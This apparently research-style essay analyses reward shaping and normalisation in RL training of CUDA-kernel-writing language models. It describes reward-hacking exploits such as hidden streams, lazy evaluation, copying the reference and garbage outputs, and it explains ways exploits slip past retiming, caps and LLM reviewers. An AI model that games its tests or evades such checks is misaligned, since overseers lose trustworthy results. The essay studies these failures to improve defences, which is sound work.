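CUDA Agent also removed training tasks whose output is constant or hardly depends on the input. GPU synchronisation blocks the hidden-stream exploit that produced CUDA-L1's false 18× speedup, whatever reward is used. So if CUDA Agent's model rarely cheated, we couldn't tell how much of that was due to the milestones and how much to these defences.

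The scores don't answer the question either. An undetected exploit counts as a fast kernel in both the reward and the final test, so if the ratio-trained model had found one that worked on many tasks, it should have scored well above 1.25×. That suggests the plain ratio failed here for ordinary reasons, such as the dominance of easy tasks, and not because the model learned to inflate its measured speedups. However, the milestone-trained model's high scores could include small exploits that the harness missed.

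Some exploits would probably get through the five-input check, which follows KernelBench's procedure. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU passed KernelBench's standard check because none of the inputs were negative. It would fail on the two training tasks that the paper prints in full, because their inputs come from a normal distribution centred on zero and half of them are negative. It could still pass on the KernelBench tasks used for the final test.

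## What remains of a cap after rewards are normalised?

CUDA Agent trains with PPO, but Kevin and CUDA-L1 use GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group of attempts. A cap lowers an exploit's reward, but it also lowers the group's standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number raises the normalised reward again. How much the cap reduces the normalised reward depends on the other rewards in the group.

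### When only one kernel earns anything

Suppose that one attempt in a group of *G* earns a reward *a* and all the others earn the same lower reward *b*. Then

- mean = *b* + (*a* − *b*) / *G*
- standard deviation = (*a* − *b*) × √(*G* − 1) / *G*
- advantage of the one attempt = (*a* − mean) / standard deviation = √(*G* − 1)

The difference between *a* and *b* cancels, so the advantage depends only on group size. It is 1.73 in a group of 4, 2.65 in a group of 8 and 3.87 in a group of 16. Some software uses *G* − 1 instead of *G* to compute the standard deviation, which changes the 3.87 to 3.75, but the advantage still doesn't depend on the rewards.

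With only two reward levels, a cap, a logarithm or a smaller weight can't change this result, because any transform that keeps the levels in order only shifts and rescales them, and normalisation removes both changes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about a transform meant to give some prompts more weight than others. Standardising within the group cancels the transform when rewards are right-or-wrong, but a non-linear transform of graded rewards partly survives. A group of two always has at most two levels, so, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference. The better attempt gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their speedups are 1.1× and 1.0× or 100× and 1.0×.

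This explains Kevin's early trouble with copying, which Baronio and colleagues attributed to normalisation. If a copy is the only success among 16 attempts, its normalised reward is 3.87 whether its raw reward is 0.01, 18.3 or the 1.3 that Kevin's formula gives. Training stops reinforcing the copy only if it gets the same reward as a failure, as it does under the rule against PyTorch's operators.

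This can quickly steer a weak model towards copying the reference. As a rough calculation, suppose the model never writes a correct kernel but copies the reference in 2% of its attempts. About 72% of groups of 16 attempts then contain only failures, so their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them. The other 28% contain at least one copy, usually exactly one, so every update on any task favours copying.

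"Disproportionately", the word that Baronio and colleagues use, can also be made precise. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update for right-or-wrong rewards. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the update from that task points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, and its length is proportional to

σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

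which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the length is proportional to σ². For a group of 16 with one success, σ is 0.24, and for a group split evenly it is 0.5. So a lone success moves the model 48% as far as an even split does if training divides by the standard deviation, and 23% as far if it doesn't. The division roughly doubles the relative weight of groups in which one kernel stands out, whether that kernel is an exploit or the model's first honest success.

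Each copy's advantage shrinks as an exploit spreads. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantage of each success as √((*N* − *k*)/*k*) when *k* attempts in a group of *N* succeed. In a group of 16, four copies each get 1.73, eight get 1.00 and fifteen get 0.26. With fifteen copies, the sixteenth attempt gets −3.87 if it is an honest kernel that fails and +3.87 if it is one that succeeds at 2×. The model can therefore still move away from the exploit, but only if honest kernels succeed often enough to make up for the failures.

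The same amplification has appeared in other fields. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of surveyed people who named the item. When only one answer in a group scores, it earns the same advantage whether one of 40 people named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a different model and a control on answer length, was stable. The paper therefore treats the problem as a worst case, not the usual outcome.

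### A group with honest kernels in it

A cap matters once the group has more than two reward levels. Suppose that, of 16 attempts under Kevin's score, 14 fail, one is an honest kernel at 1× and one is an exploit at 18×. After normalisation, the exploit gets +3.86 and the honest kernel gets +0.02, so training barely reinforces the one real success. A 3× cap that limited the exploit's score to 3.3 would lower its normalised reward only to +3.59, but would raise the honest kernel's to +1.21.

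In the table's more mixed group of eight attempts, two fail, five are legitimate kernels with speedups between 1.0× and 2.0×, and one is an exploit that the harness measures at 18×. Failures earn 0 under the plain ratio and the 3× cap. Under CudaPerf's clipped logarithm they earn −1 here, the penalty for a kernel that compiles but fails half its tests. The milestones assume that torch.compile runs 1.3 times as fast as eager mode, so a kernel needs a speedup of about 1.37× to earn the top reward of 3.

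| Kernel | Plain ratio | 3× cap | Clipped log₂ | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | −0.54 | −1.31 | −1.01 | −1.58 |
| 1.0× | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 1.1× | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.24 | +0.32 |
| 1.2× | −0.33 | −0.01 | −0.15 | +0.32 |
| 1.4× | −0.30 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.95 |
| 2.0× | −0.19 | +0.85 | +0.35 | +0.95 |
| Exploit at 18× | +2.63 | +1.93 | +2.38 | +0.95 |

When the reward is the plain speedup ratio, every legitimate kernel has a negative advantage, including the one that doubled PyTorch's speed. Without the exploit, that kernel's advantage among the remaining seven attempts would be +1.54. The exploit also shrinks the gap in advantage between a correct 1.0× kernel and a failure from 1.48 to 0.18.

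The 3× cap cuts the exploit's reward by 83%, from 18 to 3, but its advantage by only 27%. The cap mainly affects the honest kernels, and the 2× kernel goes from being mildly discouraged to clearly reinforced. The clipped logarithm does less because its limit of 4 corresponds to a 16× speedup. It lowers the exploit's reward only from log₂ 18 = 4.17 to 4, which is still far above the rest.

A harsher penalty for failure reduces the exploit's advantage. If the two failures didn't compile, CudaPerf's reward would give them −3 instead of −1. The exploit's advantage would then fall from +2.38 to +1.91, about the same as under the 3× cap, and the 2× kernel would get +0.48. Lower rewards for failures widen the group's spread, so the exploit accounts for less of it.

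The milestone column is only for comparison, because PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. CUDA Agent would subtract the same value-model prediction from the rewards of all three kernels that earn 3, so the results would be equal there too.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026, a separate team from CUDA-L1's) proves the general version of the plain-ratio column. In a group of *G* attempts, no attempt's advantage can exceed √(*G* − 1), however large its reward. As one reward grows, its advantage approaches that limit and the differences among the other advantages shrink towards zero. In a group of eight the limit is 2.65. The 18× exploit already has an advantage of 2.63, so a 374× exploit's advantage could hardly be higher.

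Normalisation therefore also limits how strongly training can reinforce one kernel. It doesn't protect the comparison among the legitimate kernels, but capping the speedup helps with that.

### CUDA-L1 clips between two normalisations

CUDA-L1's defence against sudden large rewards, which Li and colleagues call reward smoothing, depends heavily on this arithmetic. It has two steps:

standardised reward = (reward − μ) / σ

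smoothed reward = standardised reward, limited to the range from −1.5 to 1.5

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution". GRPO then normalises the smoothed rewards again within each group. The aim is to keep the model from giving too much priority to any single high-reward solution, legitimate or not.

Li and colleagues set the cap at 1.5 because they regard a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch as already significant. But they apply it after standardising the rewards, so it falls 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, not at 1.5×. In the group of eight, the mean speedup is 3.09× and the standard deviation is 5.67, so the cap falls at about 11.6×. If most kernels ran close to PyTorch's speed, with a mean of 1× and a standard deviation of 0.2, it would fall at 1.3×.

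The paper also doesn't specify which rewards make up the distribution. The answer decides whether the smoothing does anything much.

Suppose first that μ and σ come from the same group that GRPO normalises afterwards. The clip reduces the exploit's standardised reward from 2.63 to 1.5 and leaves the other seven rewards unchanged. The second normalisation then raises the exploit back to 2.60 and moves the 2× kernel from −0.19 to −0.08. If the exploit is the only kernel in its group that earns anything, the smoothing has no effect, because the clipped rewards still take only two values and normalise to the same result as before.

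If μ and σ instead come from a long record of rewards across many tasks, with a mean of, say, 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the clip works like a cap at 2.4×. In the group of eight, the exploit ends up at +1.59 and the honest 2× kernel at +1.09, a better result than the 3× cap gives. This reading makes more sense of the method, and it resembles the moving limit that the Stanford lab computes from its last 100 rewards.

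A limit based on past rewards becomes less effective if exploits are common, because they raise both μ and σ, and the limit rises with them. If a share *p* of the recorded kernels are exploits with the same false speedup and the rest run at about 1×, each exploit lies √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the mean, whatever its speedup. That is less than 1.5 once *p* passes 31%, so the clip no longer lowers the exploits' rewards. In CUDA-L1's early training, 32.8% of the generated kernels hid work on extra streams. Real speedups vary much more than in this example, but the smoothing would probably have lost most of its effect at about the point where the exploit had become widespread. It works best against a rare outlier, such as a timing error.

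Li and colleagues don't isolate the effect of smoothing. They compare versions of CUDA-L1 that differ in their training stages and in how they choose example kernels for the prompt, but they include no run with smoothing switched off. They describe smoothing only as a step in the parameter update, so the example kernels in the prompt are probably still listed with their raw speedups.

### Clipping before or after the division

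The order of the steps matters as much as the limit. If CUDA-L1 skipped the second normalisation, the exploit would stay at 1.5, but the honest 2× kernel would stay at −0.19. The clip comes after the division by a standard deviation that includes the 18× speedup, so the honest kernels' rewards are already squeezed together. A cap on the speedup itself applies before the standard deviation is computed, so it both limits the exploit and spreads out the honest kernels' rewards.

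Li, Tian and colleagues build their method around this distinction. They estimate a centre for the group that outliers hardly move, subtract it from each reward, and pass the difference *u* through the function

*u* / √(1 + (*u*/κ)²)

Small differences stay almost unchanged, while large ones level off at κ. The scale to divide by is computed only after this step. The result resembles a smooth cap that varies by task.

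Their method of finding the centre is elaborate, but the median is a reasonable substitute in a small example. In the group of eight, the median speedup is 1.15×. With κ at 1, the exploit's advantage is +1.74 and the honest 2× kernel's is +1.13, an improvement on the fixed 3× cap.

The adaptive centre would suit the uneven tasks in KernelBench, since each task's limit would be near the speeds the model reaches on it, whether the reference is wasteful or nearly optimal. But it relies on most attempts being free of exploits. If five of eight attempts used the same exploit, that exploit would set the centre. Li, Tian and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, summarisation and tool use, where it beat the method they had modified, but they did not test it on kernels.

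The lone exploit remains a problem. If the other 15 attempts all earn 0, the median is 0 and the exploit gets an advantage of nearly 4, slightly worse than under GRPO. The remedy is the minimum value that the formula adds to the scale to keep it from getting close to zero. With that minimum at 0.5 and κ at 1, a lone exploit at 18× would get +1.79 and a lone copy at 1× would get +1.33. The size of the reward affects the advantage again because the group's spread no longer sets the whole denominator.

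### Leaving out the standard deviation

*Dr. Kernel* uses turn-level REINFORCE leave-one-out (TRLOO), which computes an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task and turn. The published formulas do not divide by a standard deviation.

The researchers chose to subtract the average of the other attempts for a different reason. GRPO's group mean includes the attempt being judged, so a rare success raises the average it is compared with. On average, this multiplies the update by 1 − 1/*N* in a group of *N*, a reduction of about 6% for the 16 attempts they use. Leaving the attempt out of the average removes this reduction. The correction is larger in later turns, where groups are smaller because some attempts have run out of room or stopped early.

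However, the leave-one-out advantage is just the mean-centred advantage multiplied by *N*/(*N* − 1), as both *Dr. Kernel* and Bay and Yearick derive. Bay and Yearick add that a slightly different learning rate would have the same effect as this constant, so dividing by the standard deviation is the only step that changes what the model is trained to maximise.

This makes one of Dr. Kernel's results hard to interpret. At every turn, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the leave-one-out estimator produced more kernels at least as fast as PyTorch than the same model trained with GRPO, which stopped improving after about 200 steps. Dr. Kernel defines its GRPO baseline without a standard deviation too, so the advantages in the two runs should have differed by a factor of 16/15 in full groups. The gap may come from the smaller groups in later turns or from luck. Or the GRPO run may have divided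 by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, in which case the comparison mainly measures the effect of that division.

Leaving out the division keeps the advantages within a group in the same proportion to each other, but it changes how much the group counts relative to the other tasks in the batch. In the group of eight, counting only the speed term, the leave-one-out advantages under the plain ratio are +17.0 for the exploit and −1.2 for the honest 2× kernel. With the 3× cap they are +2.0 and +0.9. A simple measure of the group's weight in the batch is the sum of its squared advantages. With the division, this sum is 8 with or without a cap. With leave-one-out, it is 336 under the plain ratio and 8.9 under the cap.

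So the cap matters much more in Dr. Kernel than it would in Kevin. The difference is clearest for a kernel that succeeds alone in a group of 16. The table uses Kevin's score, which gives 1.3 to a copy and 18.3 to an 18× exploit, or 3.3 to the exploit if speedup is capped at 3×.

| Lone success | Divide by the group's standard deviation | No division (leave-one-out) | Divide by the batch's standard deviation |
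|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 3.87 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 18× exploit, capped at 3× | 3.87 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 18× exploit, no cap | 3.87 | 18.3 | 10.1 |

The last column follows *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason in fewer words. Its length limit leaves many groups with only one correct answer. To keep those groups from producing outsized updates, it uses the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. The figures are for a batch of eight tasks in which the scores on the other seven average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

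Both alternatives reduce the reinforcement for a lone copy, the exploit that stopped Kevin's smaller model from learning. Without a cap, both make an exploit that inflates the speedup far worse than ordinary GRPO does, because they remove the limit of √(*G* − 1). A project that drops the group's standard deviation therefore needs to bound the speedup, as Dr. Kernel does.

*daVinci-kernel* may not enforce the 3× limit, since its published reward formula omits it. Fu and colleagues use the same leave-one-out advantage, and their formulas don't divide by a standard deviation either, although they mention "advantage normalization" once. If their code also omits the limit, an exploit with an 18× speedup would earn the full 19 or more.

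The exploit would also affect how Fu and colleagues train the model to pick techniques from the library. The reward for a choice is the average, over four attempts, of the best reward each attempt reaches with the chosen techniques in the prompt. If one attempt recorded a false 18× speedup and the other three failed, the false result would add at least 4.75 to that average without the cap, compared with 1 or a little more with it. Training would then favour whichever techniques happened to be in the prompt.

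Most evidence on whether to divide rewards by their group's standard deviation comes from outside kernel writing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division helped when rewards were graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. When the true rewards in a group are close together, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by it amplifies the noise. The paper's noisy rewards came from a model that scores text, but noisy timings of correct kernels near 1× speedup produce similar rewards. AMD's researchers also considered omitting the division critical to their Triton training. However, dividing keeps easy tasks from outweighing hard ones, though a cap on the speedup makes this less necessary.

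### Passing an exploit's reward back to earlier turns

Kevin's discounted sum over turns adds another step between the score and the advantage. Suppose the first three kernels in a four-turn sequence fail, and the fourth is an exploit that scores 18.3. The rewards are

- turn four: 18.3
- turn three: 0.4 × 18.3 = 7.32
- turn two: 0.16 × 18.3 = 2.93
- turn one: 0.064 × 18.3 = 1.17

The broken kernel on turn one earns almost as much as a correct 1× kernel with no later improvement, which gets 1.3. The broken kernel on turn three earns more than twice as much as turn three of a correct sequence that reaches 2× on turns three and four, which gets 2.3 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 3.22. A 3× cap on the speedup would reverse that order, because the broken kernel on turn three would then get only 1.32. The cap protects correct kernels here in much the same way as it did in the group of eight.

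If nothing else in the task succeeds, the cap again makes no difference. With the other 60 rewards in the task's pool of 64 at zero, the four turns of the exploiting sequence get advantages of +0.29, +1.00, +2.80 and +7.28, whether the score is 18.3, 3.3 or 1.3. The ceiling for a single kernel is √63, or 7.94, about twice what it was in single-turn training. Baronio and colleagues tried 64 sequences per task, which would raise the ceiling to about 16, but they kept 16 sequences because the extra ones didn't make the kernels noticeably faster.

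Pooling the turns also has an effect that doesn't depend on exploits. The reward for a kernel on turn one includes discounted scores from three later turns, while the reward for a kernel on turn four includes none. If every attempt in all 16 sequences were the same correct 1× kernel, the rewards for turns one to four would be 2.11, 2.03, 1.82 and 1.30. Normalising them together gives advantages of +0.94, +0.68, +0.02 and −1.63, so training would discourage the kernel on turn four even though it is identical to the others.

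This effect might have contributed to a problem that Baronio and colleagues report, although it would be weaker than in the example because real groups contain many failures. In longer runs, their model began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn and then in earlier ones. They attributed this to general instability and delayed it by changing how they scale the loss by response length and by limiting the size of each update.

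*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trains agents that take up to about 50 steps per attempt, and it also pools every step of every attempt into one group. It shows that a small, strictly capped bonus can still control the advantages if it causes most of the differences in reward within the group. As long as it does, lowering its weight doesn't change the update. The same reasoning applies to Kevin's correctness bonus of 0.3. In a group where every correct kernel is very slow, that bonus accounts for nearly all the differences in reward, and a bonus of 0.1 would have much the same effect.

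Dr. Kernel compares each turn only with the same turn of other attempts, which avoids penalising the last turn, but it adds up later rewards without a discount. If an attempt produces two broken kernels and then an exploit, all three turns therefore receive the exploit's full reward, which is between 4 and 5 with the 3× limit and between 19 and 20 without it. An honest attempt that matches PyTorch's speed on every turn earns at least 6 on turn one, so the exploiting attempt has the better first turn only without the limit.

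## How are implausibly large speedups caught and discounted?

Every formula so far gives the same reward for a 64× reading whether it comes from a real gain, a timing error or an exploit. Li and colleagues tried to tell these apart before assigning the reward. CUDA-L1's harness times each kernel for half an hour and times suspiciously fast ones again on a second GPU. A separate language model reviews the code whenever the reward jumps.

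### Half an hour per kernel

For each kernel, Li and colleagues go through six steps to get one speedup:

1. They use a dedicated GPU, because timings on shared GPUs varied much more, even when the GPU looked nearly idle.
2. They run the kernel and the reference in pairs, in random order, because whichever runs second usually benefits from a warmed-up GPU.
3. They repeat this for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million pairs, so random jitter mostly averages out.
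4. They split the measured speedups into seven buckets and average each one. If the variance between the seven averages is above 0.005, they discard the evaluation, because conditions on the GPU probably weren't stable.
5. They take the median of the seven averages, so that one or two odd buckets can't move the result far.
6. They cut the result to two decimal places, rounding toward 1. A speedup of 1.118× becomes 1.11× and 0.992× becomes 1.00×, so a gain of less than 1% earns nothing.

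This is expensive. Scoring a group of 16 attempts at one task takes eight GPU-hours.

The variance limit catches large outliers, so the median only matters for smaller errors. The limit of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, and a single bucket that differs from the other six by more than about 0.2 exceeds it. If six buckets average 1.10× and one averages 1.25×, the variance is within the limit, the mean is 1.12× and the median is 1.10×.

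The limit is also much stricter for fast kernels. A standard deviation of 0.07 is 7% of a 1× speedup but only 0.1% of a 64× speedup, so a kernel with a real 64× speedup needs extremely steady measurements to pass step 4. A limit on relative variation would be equally strict at every speedup. The paper also doesn't explain how measurements are assigned to buckets. A slow drift in the GPU's speed shows up as a difference between buckets if each one covers a few consecutive minutes, but it goes unnoticed if the assignment is random, because every bucket then contains the same mixture of early and late measurements.

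### A second GPU

Some false speedups remained after all six steps, and Li and colleagues attribute them to turbulence in the GPU. They therefore repeat the measurement on another GPU of the same type whenever a speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous maximum. They accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

The second condition matters only when the previous maximum is below 1.5×, since doubling anything higher already gives more than 3×. This is common, because even CUDA-L1's final kernels have a median speedup of 1.42×.

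Repeating the evaluation on another GPU works well against random errors. If one evaluation in a thousand gives a false large speedup, two independent evaluations both do so about once in a million, and the two results would also have to agree to within 10%. The other GPU has to be of the same type because real speedups change with the hardware.

Measuring again on a second GPU doesn't catch errors that repeat there. The hidden-stream exploit stops the timer early on any GPU, so the false speedup appears in both measurements. A slow reference is also slow on both GPUs.

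Lazy evaluation, an exploit that GitHub users found in CUDA-L1's kernels, is another example. The kernel returns an object that stores the two input matrices and multiplies them only when other code reads the values. The harness stops the clock before the multiplication happens. The correctness check then reads the values, which triggers the multiplication and gives the right answer. Repeating the timing, even on many GPUs, would give the same false speedup.

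Li and colleagues fixed this with a more specific test, which they could write only because the exploit was already known. Before the timer stops, the harness now checks that the output is an ordinary PyTorch tensor, on the right device, with memory allocated to it.

### A model that reviews the code

When a kernel's reward jumps sharply, a separate language model reads the code and judges whether it exploits the harness. This review is meant to catch repeated exploits, and the model's prompt includes the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. Li and colleagues add each new exploit they detect to the database.

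The paper gives no accuracy figure for the reviewer, but in their blog post Li and colleagues identify it as DeepSeek-R1 and report that its detection accuracy is over 60%. The database holds more than 500 exploit patterns, and including similar cases improved accuracy by 25%. When a speedup exceeds a suspicious level, such as 10× on a simple operation, they also check whether the outputs are consistent and how much memory and GPU time the kernel used.

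It's unclear what "detection accuracy" measures. If it is the share of exploits the reviewer catches, it misses up to 40% of them. If it is the share of verdicts that are right, 60% could be poor, because over 30% of the generated kernels attempted some kind of hack, and a reviewer that approved everything would be right nearly 70% of the time on an ordinary sample. The reviewer checks only sudden jumps, which probably contain a higher share of exploits, but the post doesn't give the figure.

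Other evidence suggests that language models are useful but unreliable at this. Lange and colleagues tuned prompts for three language-model reviewers that look for ordinary mistakes in kernels. The reviewers were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about wrong numerical results, on balanced sets of only 30 kernels each. Exploits are probably harder to spot, since they compile and their output passes the check.

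Training also teaches the model to write more exploits of the kind that the reviewer misses, because those receive the full reward and the ones it catches receive none. Adding cases to the database helps only after someone has noticed the new exploit by other means.

A missed exploit can also spread through the prompt. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, gave agents 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks, without training them. Once an agent had used an exploit, it tended to repeat it in later attempts. The same could happen in CUDA-L1, whose prompts reuse high-scoring kernels.

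An easier defence is to tell the model not to cheat. CUDA-L1's prompt forbids caching results and changing a task's parameters, but Li and colleagues concluded that prompting alone was not enough to stop the stream exploit. Hari and colleagues tested this more directly by adding instructions against gaming and against relying on PyTorch to the prompts of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the set-up with the most violations, attempts that only called PyTorch fell from 345 to 51, but attempts that their reviewer labelled as gaming rose from 50 to 95. Gaming rose in two of the four set-ups and fell in the other two.

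### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for fast kernels, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100× over PyTorch. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that within the same week, people who tried the kernels found that they made training slower, with one user reporting a 3× slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's original code.

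In a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana confirmed that the speedups were not real. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, made its harness more robust and promised to revise its paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha as expecting the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1× to 2×. Lange and colleagues at Sakana later reported an average speedup of 1.49×, within that range, after removing the compromised tasks.

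CUDA-L1's second GPU would probably not have caught the memory exploit in Sakana's kernels, because the exploit doesn't depend on random fluctuation. The problem was exposed when other people ran the kernels outside Sakana's harness. Measuring a suspicious kernel with a separately written harness, ideally inside a real training job, would be a stronger test than measuring it again with the same harness.

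Hari and colleagues also checked the roughly 30,000 kernels that Sakana published. For each of 57 tasks, they had a language model review the fastest kernel that Sakana's data listed as correct, moving on to the next fastest if the model rejected it. The model reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52. Some of the rejected kernels were valid code that only called PyTorch. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13× over Sakana's PyTorch baseline.

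### Physical limits

A chip can do only so many operations per second, so some speedups are impossible. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated version of the benchmark, recommends comparing each kernel's running time with this limit. The shortest possible time is

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

Its example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip's peak is about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving 96 megabytes to and from the GPU's main memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel that finishes in under 0.138 milliseconds therefore can't have done the whole multiplication. The estimate ignores launch overhead and assumes perfect use of the chip, so even a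 kernel that comes close to the limit deserves a closer look.

This is a better threshold than a fixed 3× speedup because it depends on the task. If the reference already takes 0.2 milliseconds, no full multiplication at this precision can be more than 1.45× as fast, so a measured 2× proves there is a problem, which CUDA-L1's 3× rule could miss. If the reference is inefficient, the limit might allow a 20× speedup.

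Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that this check would have caught. The startup was testing an agent on AMD's MI300X chip when a kernel combining a linear layer, dropout and softmax reached a measured speedup of 104.89×. The kernel had requested 256 bytes more fast shared memory than the chip has. The software launched it anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds. Doing the real computation in that time would have taken about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, far more than the chip can do.

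The garbage output passed the correctness check because the tolerance was too loose. Softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, so in a row of 16,384 numbers a typical value is about 0.00006. The check accepted errors of up to 0.001, about 16 times as large, so almost any row of tiny numbers would have passed. Wafer's other defences, mostly adopted from CUDA-L2, did not catch it either. The team investigated only because the speedup looked wrong.

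Wafer then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-identical outputs. This catches garbage output, which changes from run to run. It doesn't catch a kernel that always returns zeros, which would still be within the tolerance on this task. It could also reject correct kernels whose threads add numbers in an unpredictable order, since the rounding differs slightly each time.

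Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA automatically reject any kernel that runs in less than 90% of the minimum time physically possible, which leaves 10% for measurement error. They use the limit for 16-bit numbers because a kernel may legitimately convert KernelBench's 32-bit inputs to 16 bits and run faster.

The check rejected few kernels because most exploits weren't fast enough to exceed the limit. On the 59 tasks, the 16-bit limit corresponds to a geometric mean speedup of 7.46× over PyTorch, while the best legitimate kernels from all runs averaged 3.91×. An exploit can therefore appear nearly twice as fast, on average, as the best legitimate kernel and still pass the check. The gap is even wider for a model in training, because its legitimate kernels are much slower than the best ones.

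Hari and colleagues also use a language model to review kernels against a description of the work each task requires. This review found kernels that skipped a step, returned a stored answer, or computed part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. For their strongest agent, which used GPT-5.2, removing everything that failed any of the checks lowered the geometric mean speedup from 5.34× to 2.85×.

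The physical limit can also reject real improvements. In CUDA-L1's diagonal-matrix task, the reference performs a full 4096 × 4096 multiplication, for which the 16-bit limit is the same 0.138 milliseconds. Scaling the rows directly only requires reading and writing a total of 134 megabytes of 32-bit numbers, which an H100 can do in 0.04 milliseconds at best and perhaps 0.08 in practice. A check based on the reference's operations would therefore reject a correct kernel as impossibly fast. Basing the limit on the best known algorithm would prevent this only if someone found the shortcut before the model did.

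*KernelBench v0.1* also makes implausible speedups less likely by using larger inputs. Dozens of the original tasks ran in microseconds on an H100, so the time to launch a kernel could dominate the measurement. The new inputs are large enough that the reference takes between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Stanford's researchers still strongly recommend inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because new exploits keep appearing as old ones are fixed.

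### Cap, review or pay nothing

A project that treats any speedup above 3× as suspicious could cap the reward at 3, send the kernel for a second timing and a review, or give it no reward. The table shows the reward for three kernels under each policy, assuming the reward is otherwise the plain speedup and rejected kernels get 0.

| Kernel | Cap at 3× | Retime and review | Pay nothing above 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
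| Real 64× gain | 3 | 64 if the reviewer approves, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Real speedup of 1×, measured once at 15× | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit measured at 2.9× | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Giving zero reward above the threshold is the worst policy for real gains. The 64× kernel gets the same reward as a broken one, so training discourages it. The rule also penalizes progress near the threshold, because a kernel that improves from 2.9× to 3.1× loses its whole reward. With timing errors of 5%, a kernel that stays at 2.9× would still be measured above the threshold about a quarter of the time. The policy makes sense only when the threshold is a physical limit that genuine speedups can't exceed without a better algorithm.

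Review is the only policy that can give the 64× kernel its full reward, but whether it does depends on the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about which gains are legitimate. Li and colleagues showcase the 120× kernel, which skips a computation whose result is always zero, whereas Hari and colleagues excluded a KernelBench task from their tests because its output is always zero and agents kept exploiting that.

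Even with the cap, the timing error gives a kernel that only matches PyTorch three times the reward it should earn. A project could fix this by timing each kernel twice and, when the results disagree, using the lower speedup rather than rejecting the kernel. A kernel with a true speedup of 1× would then keep its reward of about 1.

None of the policies affects an exploit measured at 2.9×, which isn't hard to produce. A kernel that matches PyTorch's real speed but hides 65% of its work on another stream would be measured at about 2.9×. If exploits above 3× earn nothing and those below it earn their measured speedup, training reinforces the ones below, even if the model doesn't know the threshold. A cap doesn't favor exploits below 3× over larger ones in this way, because an exploit measured at 18× earns as much as one measured at 3×.

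CUDA-L1's rule about doubling the previous maximum makes this a little harder. If the best kernel so far on a task runs at 1.2×, a jump to 2.9× triggers a second timing. But an exploit can avoid the second timing by reaching 2.3× first and then 2.9×. Even if the rule were triggered, the second timing would confirm the exploit's speedup.

Reviewing some kernels that don't look suspicious is a better way to find exploits below the threshold. CUDA-L1 already spends 30 GPU-minutes on each kernel, so having a language model read every one would probably add little compute. But a reviewer that wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate kernels it reads would take the reward from 5% of all legitimate kernels if it read everything, and from far fewer if it read only the fast ones.

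A cap lowers the share of exploits above the threshold that the reviewer has to catch. Suppose an exploit measured at 18× earns 0 if the reviewer catches it and its full reward otherwise. For such exploits to earn less on average than an honest 2× kernel, the reviewer has to catch about 89% of them without a cap, but only about 33% with a cap at 3×. If "over 60%" is the share of exploits that CUDA-L1's reviewer catches, that rate would be high enough with the cap but not without it.

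## Do these transforms make an undetected exploit less rewarding?

A cap or a logarithm lowers the reward for an exploit that inflates the measured speedup. Under Kevin's score, a kernel with a false speedup of 18× earns 18.3, or 3.3 if the speed term is capped at 3×. But training compares kernels with each other, and an exploit that passes every check still earns more than a legitimate kernel, or at worst the same.

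### Why the exploit never falls behind

The argument has three premises:

1. The exploit passes the correctness check, so it collects the speed term.
2. The harness measures the exploit as at least as fast as the honest kernel.
3. Among kernels that pass, the reward depends only on the measured speedup and never falls as the speedup rises.

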